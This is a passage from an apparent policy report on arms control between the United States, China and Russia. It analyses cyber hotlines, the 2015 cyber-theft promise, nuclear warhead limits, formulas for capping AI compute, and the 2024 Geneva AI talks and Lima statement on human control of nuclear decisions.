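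According to NBC Philadelphia, one message went out on 31 October, eight days before the vote. It warned that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, and found substantive information in only three. The Americans sent technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection to it and said Russia had been a victim of some of the same activity.

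The equipment worked, and the Americans could make a serious threat in private. But the line did not help establish who had done the hacking, and Russian officials could deny an accusation over a secure link as easily as at a press conference. The exchange does not show whether the warning deterred anything on election day.

### A promise between Washington and Beijing

The US–China understanding came after two years of American pressure. In February 2013, the US security company Mandiant published a report that traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, and China suspended a joint cyber working group in protest. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers. That September, a week before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama told American business leaders that his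 administration was preparing measures that would significantly strain the relationship.

On 25 September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. According to the text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious activity and to report back on the resulting investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. A hotline would handle problems with these requests.

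The promise did not cover cyber weapons or spying for national security, which both governments meant to continue. Whether it covered a theft depended on the thief's purpose, which an outsider usually cannot find out. A group that copies an American company's navigation software, for example, may want it for a missile or for a product.

### What happened to the hacking

Nine months later, FireEye, a US security company that had bought Mandiant, tried to measure the effect. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed what 72 groups had done since early 2013, all of which FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 cases in which one of these groups had broken into a network, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

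FireEye's monthly count of active compromises fell by more than 90 percent, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The count reflects how many networks the groups were inside at the time, so an intrusion that lasted for months probably appears in each month's figure. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported the decline as a sign that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

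FireEye itself was more careful. The decline had begun in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The count dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes that had been taking place for years". Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye also credited American legal action and the public exposure of Chinese hacking. It had an interest in crediting exposure, since Mandiant's 2013 report was one of the best-known examples. But FireEye also sold protection from Chinese hackers, so it had little to gain by reporting a decline.

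The data were also limited to what FireEye saw through its customers and investigations, and the same decline would have appeared if hackers had become better at hiding. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. FireEye did not see any data being taken, so it could not say whether these intrusions broke the promise.

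The US government later concluded that the theft had continued. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative found that China was still conducting and supporting intrusions into American commercial networks. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said that their activity violated China's commitment. Neither is disinterested evidence, since the first finding was used to justify tariffs and the second was an allegation that no court had tested. If they are right, the promise brought a lull at best. The threat of sanctions probably did more to produce that lull than the dialogue, because the count was already close to its lowest when the dialogue had barely started.

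### Why nobody capped cyber weapons

Bad relations may be one reason the agreements set no limits. The US–Russia working group had only a few months before Russia annexed Crimea, too little time for a fair test of whether talks lead to limits. In *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), American and Russian contributors, writing separately, both concluded that mistrust ruled out a binding agreement for the time being. The American contributors also feared that Moscow would use negotiations mainly for publicity.

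But rivals on bad terms have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. In 1978 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over anti-satellite weapons but reached no agreement, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The same two governments signed a second treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, so politics can't easily explain the different outcomes.

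Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use this contrast to argue that the technology itself matters. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also compared how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. They describe a "dead zone" for arms control where military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widespread. They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons and drones. Only one of the five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems.

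Missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed its missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, and US intelligence could tell them apart. This helps explain why the 1972 limits came so long after the first spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended, so the close match between their scores and the outcomes deserves some caution, but the documents they quote on rockets and satellites are persuasive.

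Cyber weapons are hard to cap, first of all, because they are hard to count. Governments can count warheads and compare totals, but *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) points out that malware is easy to copy and that its owner can rebuild it after destroying it. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of strength, because many cyber weapons work only against one particular system. It is also unclear what to count. Joseph Nye observes in Project Syndicate's *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia* that the only difference between a weapon and a harmless program may be a single line of code or the user's intent.

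A trained AI model is also a file, so a cap on models would face the same problem: a laboratory could delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep ten more. A cap on chips would avoid this problem because copying a chip requires a factory, but it is harder to determine what a given number of chips can do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers it defensible to monitor the computing power used in training for now but, like the critics of compute thresholds, does not expect it to remain a good measure of capability.

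Disclosure is a worse problem for cyber weapons than for almost any other kind. Many of them exploit a flaw that the target does not know about and could repair once the owner showed the weapon to an inspector, whereas a missile works just as well after the other side has counted it. Inspectors would also need access to almost every government network, because programmers can write malware anywhere, and they would learn where those networks are weak. Spying could not replace inspection the way satellites did for missiles because, as Borghard and Lonergan note, a government that finds a foreign intruder in its network cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

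The danger in inspecting an AI model is theft. An inspector who obtained the file would have a working copy, and the owner would lose its lead, although its own copy would still run. A government that reveals how many chips it has gives away much less, and the chips remain as useful as before. Checking what the chips are doing is more sensitive. Daley warns that it could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which data centres do national security work.

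The remaining obstacle is attribution, because a government could not enforce a limit on cyber weapons or their use without proving who had broken it. Zabierek and colleagues report that American officials were unwilling to give Moscow all the evidence it asked for, because doing so would expose how they had obtained it. There is also no agreed standard of proof. AI agents raise the same difficulty. If one breaks into a foreign network, the victim has to establish whose model it was, who was running it and whether anyone ordered the attack. A warning over the AI incident channel of September 2026 could therefore meet the same denial as the American messages of 2016.

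Attribution matters less for a limit on chips than for a limit on cyberattacks, because a state would break the limit by holding too many chips, and any undeclared data centre would be on some state's territory. Attribution becomes harder, though still easier than for cyberattacks, when companies rent chips abroad or split a training run between several countries.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, and think that controls on it face insurmountable challenges. Their argument concerns AI systems, whose military purpose would be hidden in code. The same chip can run a chatbot or plan an air strike, but inspectors would not need to tell these uses apart to enforce a ceiling on all advanced chips. Such a ceiling would restrict civilian AI as much as military AI, and neither government had to accept a restriction like that on its economy when they limited missiles.

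For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead of limits on what states possess. The 2015 promise was such a rule. It required no counting or inspections, but the United States could detect a violation only after a company's information had been stolen.

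## China's refusal of numerical limits on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are easier to limit than cyber weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limits by 1972, but China has never accepted a numerical limit on its own. China's arsenal is far smaller than the American or the Russian one, and most formulas for a limit would either keep it smaller or shrink it further. China also has less computing power than the United States, so it could well repeat its arguments about warheads in a negotiation over chips.

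### The talks of 2023 and the end of New START

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first nuclear arms-control talks in almost five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department, led the Chinese side. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the Americans pressed China to be more open about its arsenal and to work on reducing the risk of war, but made little progress.

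The two sides did not meet again. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which had begun long before the talks. China gave up only a meeting by doing this. Beijing may have wanted to punish Washington by withholding something it valued, or it may have had little interest in the American proposals and used the arms sales as a reason to stop.

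New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Putin publicly offered to keep observing these limits for another year. Trump rejected the offer, according to *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny. He wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. The three largest nuclear powers entered their first summit with no treaty limiting the size of their arsenals.

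### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, a few hours after Trump and Xi had met separately. Trump had pushed for talks on "denuclearisation". In his opening remarks he called the three countries "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons", but he did not propose a ceiling or a cut.

Trump had been more specific on Fox News that morning. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked in reply whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. He found that hard, though he also thought a country needed only about ten weapons.

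Xinhua's *Xi makes four points on how major countries should get along* (2026) reported that Xi wanted countries to ban nuclear weapons completely and destroy them "over time". China has long held this position, which sets no deadline. His practical proposals were regular high-level meetings, open lines of communication and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

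Putin's opening statement, which appears in Gândul's *Declarația integrală a lui Vladimir Putin la întâlnirea trilaterală de la Shenzhen*, covered the United Nations, trade, food, energy, terrorism and Ukraine, but made no proposal on nuclear weapons. Afterwards he praised the talks for helping the three sides "better understand one another", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

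The leaders issued a declaration with four points. The English version in Global Times' *Full text* (2026) and the Russian one in Interfax's *Текст* (2026) have the same content:

1. The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and stressed the immunity of state officials.
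4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

The words about nuclear war go back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated them in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a dialogue was new, but it included no number, timetable or monitoring. The leaders also did not appoint delegations, according to Bonnie Glaser in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026). They left out Xi's crisis mechanisms too, according to an analysis from the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, relayed in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين*.

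The next day, Trump told reporters that China had agreed for the first time to discuss nuclear risks with both other countries, according to TASS's *China agreed for first time for joint nuclear risks consultations*. The three-way format was new, but China already belonged to a forum with the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which an analysis by Portal Obronny dates to 2010. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, thinks the forum has achieved nothing measurable in arms control, according to the same analysis.

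Russian officials soon lowered expectations further. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported on 20 November that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov thought the conditions for official disarmament talks were missing, with or without China. Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported six days later that Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov had said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, though diplomats could still arrange further steps among themselves.

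### Beijing's argument and the American reply

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Chinese officials therefore argue that the two larger powers have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm first. When Trump predicted in August 2025 that China would join talks on denuclearisation, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to USAfrica's *China rejects U.S. push to join nuclear talks with Russia* (2025). In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the ministry's arms-control department, said China would join talks the day after the United States agreed to come down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

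The size of the gap depends on which warheads are counted. The figures above 5,000 include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without those, the American stockpile is about 3,700 and the Russian about 4,400, so the United States has roughly six times as many warheads as China, not eight. Counting only warheads mounted on missiles would make China look weaker, since it is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage in peacetime.

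Secrecy also matters more to the side with fewer weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough of them survive an attack to strike back. Portal Obronny argues that openness would help an enemy find the weapons, so a better offer could not win China's consent. This argument is stronger against inspections than against disclosing only the total number of weapons. Outsiders already publish estimates of that number, and an attacker could not use it to locate the weapons. But another government would want to check the number, which could mean visiting the places where China keeps its weapons.

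The United States replies that the gap is closing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the Chinese arsenal at 500 warheads in 2024, 90 more than a year earlier. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2025 assessment projects 1,000 by the end of the decade. Growing from just over 600 to that number would take about 100 new warheads a year, close to the recent pace. Trump's forecast that China will catch up within ten years is much less plausible. China would have to add about 310 warheads a year just to reach today's American stockpile, more than three times as many as it added in the year to 2024.

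Even the slower growth is hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim that it keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security". A Chinese official could argue that the minimum rises whenever the United States improves its missile defences, but if so, it has no fixed upper bound and Washington can't plan around it.

China benefits from delaying a freeze on warheads. A freeze today would leave the United States with about eight times as many as China, counting retired ones, but a freeze once China has 1,000 would reduce that to five times as many. China can take part in talks without giving up this gain. Talks also give it standing as an equal and may reduce the danger of an accidental war, so it has enough reason to accept them while refusing numerical limits.

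Portal Obronny argues, more harshly, that talks without verification give China status and time to keep building. This is close to the substitute hypothesis, but the timing supports it only weakly, because the Chinese arsenal kept growing after Beijing suspended the talks in 2024. The build-up evidently did not depend on dialogue. A better test would be whether Washington drops its demand for limits once the new dialogue begins.

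There are faint signs that China has softened its demand for American cuts. Fu wanted the United States to cut to the Chinese level. If Trump reported the recent answer correctly, China now asks for 2,000 fewer American weapons, which would leave the United States with about 1,700 in its stockpile. The Arms Control Association also noted that Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen omitted the usual demand for deep cuts first. However, Trump was paraphrasing a private exchange, and Xi may have left the demand out of his speech without changing his policy. In *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Kang still describes the demand as China's position.

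China accepts some obligations that don't limit how many weapons it can have. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of certain missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States and others before tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a three-way version of the agreement with Russia one of the more feasible next steps, since it would require China to reveal when it is about to launch a missile but not how many it has.

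### What three formulas do to unequal stocks

Suppose one country has 5,000 warheads and another has 600. An equal ceiling, an equal percentage cut and a freeze would each apply the same rule to both countries, but they would have very different effects.

| Formula | Country with 5,000 | Country with 600 | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Must scrap 4,000 | May build 400 more | 1 to 1, if the smaller side builds up |
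| Equal cut of 50 percent | Keeps 2,500 | Keeps 300 | 8.3 to 1 |
| Freeze | Keeps 5,000 | Keeps 600 | 8.3 to 1 |

The larger country would object to an equal ceiling because it would have to make all the cuts while its rival expanded. A freeze would make a temporary gap permanent, so the smaller country would object to that. If China would otherwise reach 1,000 warheads, a freeze would prevent it from building 400 of them, while the United States would forgo only whatever increase it had planned.

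Cutting both countries' stocks by the same percentage leaves the ratio between them unchanged and may leave the smaller country without a deterrent, even though the larger country scraps many more weapons. In an invented example, a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of either side's warheads, and missile defences stop 40 of those fired in return. With 600 warheads, the smaller country has 60 left after the attack and gets 20 through. After a 50 percent cut, it has 30 left and gets none through, while the larger country, cut from 5,000 warheads to 2,500 and attacked in the same way, still gets 210 through. The example shows why China worries about American missile defences as well as the number of American warheads.

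An equal ceiling is easier to agree on if it is close to what the larger side already has. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it loaded every launcher it has. The United States, Russia and China could all promise to stay below 700 without scrapping much, and China would not have to accept a lower limit than the others. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing might accept this, but warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Washington most wants to stop China's expansion, and this ceiling would do little to achieve that.

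Weaker powers have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British fleet. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. The Japanese navy resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A weaker power can accept an unequal limit if it gets something else it wants, but the limit may not last once that power thinks it can do better.

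### The same formulas applied to compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) gives the best-known public estimate of national shares of AI computing power, using data that the research institute Epoch AI publishes. As of March 2025, about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. This five-to-one ratio is a little smaller than the nuclear ratio between the two countries.

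The estimate is well over a year old, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Chinese owners also have good reason not to disclose clusters that contain restricted American chips. If the dataset covered 15 percent of the total, and the United States had 60 percent of the rest and China 25 percent, the United States would have about 2.6 times China's capacity. The figures also count clusters by location, not by who owns or rents them.

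If the United States has 75 units of compute and China 15, the formulas give the following results:

| Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 40 | Must switch off 35 | May add 25 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | Keeps 37.5 | Keeps 7.5 |
| Freeze | Keeps 75 | Keeps 15 |

China would probably object to the percentage cut and the freeze on compute for the same reasons it gives on nuclear weapons. It might object even more strongly, because a country can have enough warheads to deter an attack without matching its rival, but there is no comparable point at which it has enough compute. The United States would resist the equal ceiling because the 35 units it had to switch off would mostly belong to companies that earn money from them, and because it would be giving up a lead it has deliberately tried to preserve.

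A freeze on computing power would also require both sides to give up much more growth than a freeze on warheads would. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. If national totals grew that fast, they would increase 16-fold in three years. By comparison, going from 600 warheads to 1,000 would increase China's arsenal by about two-thirds. A freeze on the number of chips instead of their computing power would let each country replace old chips with faster ones, which would favour the United States as long as it had access to better chips.

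Rapid growth does offer one way around unequal starting points, which is to set an equal ceiling above what either side has now. If the ceiling were 150 units, nobody would have to switch anything off. Doubling every nine months, the United States would reach it after nine months and China after about 30. The delay between them depends only on the ratio and the pace of growth:

delay = log₂(75 ÷ 15) × 9 months ≈ 21 months

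At a ratio of 2.6 to 1, the delay would be about 12 months. The United States would in effect agree to give up its lead in computing power by a roughly predictable date. But the calculation assumes that China could obtain chips as fast as the United States, which it cannot do while American export controls remain in force. If China could not reach the ceiling, the agreement would affect it much like a freeze.

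The choice of formula also affects how each side would want to misreport its stock of chips. Under a freeze or a percentage cut, a government gains by overstating its present stock, since it can then add chips later or pretend to scrap chips it never had. Under an equal ceiling, a government close to the limit gains by understating its stock. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on a formula before deciding what inspectors should look for.

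## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the Lima statement on nuclear decisions

American and Chinese officials have never publicly discussed a formula for limiting compute. Before their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. The Chinese delegation protested against the restrictions anyway. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

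### The agreement at Woodside

On 15 November 2023, at a country estate in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described the purpose of the talks as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and making AI safer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed the talks among areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. Xi also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China's legitimate interests. Apart from that complaint, neither government referred to computing power.

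The Los Angeles Times has since reported that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about setting up an emergency line for AI. Neither government announced one at the time.

Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, called the agreement on AI modest. Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI, advised Washington to learn about China's rules and exchange good practice before aiming for binding agreements, because each country's own regulations would do more to make AI systems safe. This advice is reasonable for safety testing, which a government can require of its own companies whatever its rival does. It applies less well to compute limits, since neither government is likely to cap its own computing power while the other's keeps growing.

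According to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal meeting.

### What Washington ruled out

Four days before the Geneva meeting, White House officials told reporters that they were aiming only for an exchange of views on the technical risks. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), the officials said the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" or joint research on frontier AI, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

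These policies included the October 2022 export controls, which the United States imposed to stop companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China (South China Morning Post, 2024). Washington had therefore excluded the subject closest to a compute limit before the talks began. China's representatives wanted the American restrictions reversed, according to China-US Focus, and were not asking for a mutual limit.

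The ban on technical collaboration may have mattered as much. If the officials meant it literally, it also excluded joint work on the inspection methods that a compute limit would need.

The United States had some reason not to negotiate over chips. Kardon, writing about military contacts after Woodside, described how China had repeatedly suspended them to show displeasure and then offered to resume them as a concession. If the United States had agreed to bargain over chips in Geneva, China could have demanded a concession on them before each later meeting on safety.

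The two governments announced different agendas for the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said they would discuss how each understood the risks of advanced AI and meant to address them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room to discuss export controls.

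### Two delegations and two accounts

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the White House's National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls.

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation. According to the Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, the delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although American officials had told reporters that military uses of AI would come up.

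The leaders of the two delegations had roughly similar ranks but different jobs. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, whereas Yang was responsible for relations with the United States and its neighbours. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls them mid-level officials, while PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* calls them high-level envoys.

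Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for AI risks. Beijing may also have put a diplomat in charge to avoid choosing between two agencies. Sheehan had pointed out in 2023 that China's internet regulator wrote the domestic AI rules, but the science ministry had led the country's delegation to a summit in Britain.

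The White House issued a second statement with the same title the day after the talks. It has little in common with the Chinese foreign ministry's account beyond the acknowledgment that AI carries risks.

| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risk | The two sides exchanged views on AI safety and managing risk | The two sides exchanged views on risks and governance, and both saw opportunities as well as risks |
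| Benefits | AI can help rich and poor countries develop, provided it is safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should support economic and social development and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| International rules | Continue to build a global consensus | Agree on a global framework and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
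| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in California |
| Computing power | No mention | No mention, except through the complaint about restrictions |

Neither government mentioned the other's complaint in its account. Washington did not specify what misuse it meant. According to Geopolitechs, it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

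Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The high hopes are hard to reconcile with the briefing four days earlier, when officials said they were not seeking any particular result. The officials may have been lowering expectations in public, or the disappointment may have grown in the two years before the newspaper published its report.

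In August 2024, Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met in Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. The second round did not take place before Biden left office.

### The agreement in Lima

The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of its nuclear weapons, and in the spring of 2024, before the Geneva meeting, the State Department pressed China and Russia to make the same pledge. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. American officials would not tell reporters whether they would prioritize the issue in Geneva.

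China agreed to the statement on nuclear decisions only after months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Biden and Xi announced the agreement on 16 November 2024, when they met during an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. A journalist later asked Sullivan why Beijing had changed its mind, since a few months earlier it had refused to sign a statement from a conference in Seoul that, by the journalist's account, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain China's decision and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

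The presidents did not sign a joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English account from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the wording after "the need" is the same. The Chinese-language account has an equivalent sentence.

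The White House added that both leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese accounts leave this out, so they include a promise about nuclear weapons but nothing about AI in the rest of the armed forces, which the two governments addressed in a 2026 pledge.

In both governments' accounts, the sentence on nuclear weapons comes directly after a passage on AI but does not mention AI. Xinhua made the connection explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), writing that humans "instead of AI" should have control.

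### What the promise covers

The agreement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to look for incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a launch, provided a human made the decision. The word "maintain" implies that both countries were already keeping humans in control, so neither had to change anything. Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

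The wording does not define human control either. Suppose a warning system reports that missiles will land in 12 minutes and recommends launching in return. A commander has to approve the launch but has no time to check the system's reasoning, and the system has been right in every exercise. If the commander always approves, the system has in effect made the decision, even though a human gave the order.

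Nobody outside the two governments could find out whether either was keeping the promise. Satellite images cannot show whether launch software waits for a human decision. An inspector would have to examine the command system itself, which is among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets because knowing how it works could help an enemy disable it. Even if the inspector found no violation, engineers could change the software the next day. In the example above, the inspector would find a working approval procedure.

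The promise depends on each government policing itself, but it may still be of some use. An officer who opposes automating a launch system can cite it, and a leader who approves the automation would be breaking a public commitment.

Sullivan told reporters that the Lima statement was a step in nuclear risk reduction, not arms control. He hoped it would become a foundation for more work on both AI and nuclear risks, because "you need to start somewhere". This is the stepping-stone hypothesis, although the further steps he mentioned were also about reducing risk. He would not predict that any would follow.

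The White House presented the Lima statement as building on the Geneva dialogue, but the evidence for this is thin. Washington had asked for the pledge before the Geneva talks, and neither government's account of the talks mentions nuclear weapons. A week after the meeting, RSIS suggested the pledge as a subject for future talks, so it evidently did not think the delegations had settled it. The Geneva meeting may have helped by getting AI onto the presidents' agenda. Records of the preparations for Lima could show whether Chhabra, Center or Yang worked on the wording.

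### Unofficial and multilateral meetings

Unofficial talks on AI had begun years before the official ones. David Edelman told Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) about his seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He and his interviewer discussed shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Another series met by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). China's former ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, took part, and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers led the American side. The organisers did not say whether compute came up. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing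 called for governments to register training runs above a certain compute or capability threshold. Each government would do this domestically, so the proposal did not limit what a country could own. Officials in Geneva may have known about this work, but neither government's account mentions it.

The two governments also took part in wider meetings, but none produced a limit on compute. In November 2023, two weeks before Woodside, both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration contains no compute threshold and, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, deals with risks such as cyberattacks, biotechnology and misinformation. In 2024, each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, adopted in March, encouraged more responsible development of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials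 head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Chinese one, adopted in July, called for help for developing countries. The Assembly later set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and planned its first session for Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate leaves out military AI and does not cover negotiating a compute ceiling. The UN setting suits Beijing better than Washington, as Beijing had asked in 2024 for the UN to take the lead. The title of a July 2026 Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, suggests that the meetings were not bringing the two governments closer.

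### After January 2025

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had no assurances from Donald Trump's incoming administration about the nuclear statement or anything else. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised Trump's team during the transition to continue the AI dialogue but found little interest. RSIS had warned the previous May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The two governments had never set a date for a second round, so there were no scheduled talks to suspend.

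When their working group collapsed in 2014, the American and Russian governments kept their three cyber channels, which had equipment and people assigned to answer them. The Geneva talks set up no equipment or staff of this kind, so nothing remained once the officials stopped meeting.

According to Geopolitechs, negotiations on AI between the United States and China came to focus on chip export controls and restrictions on compute. These were American restrictions rather than a limit shared by both countries. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, a policy research group, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance.

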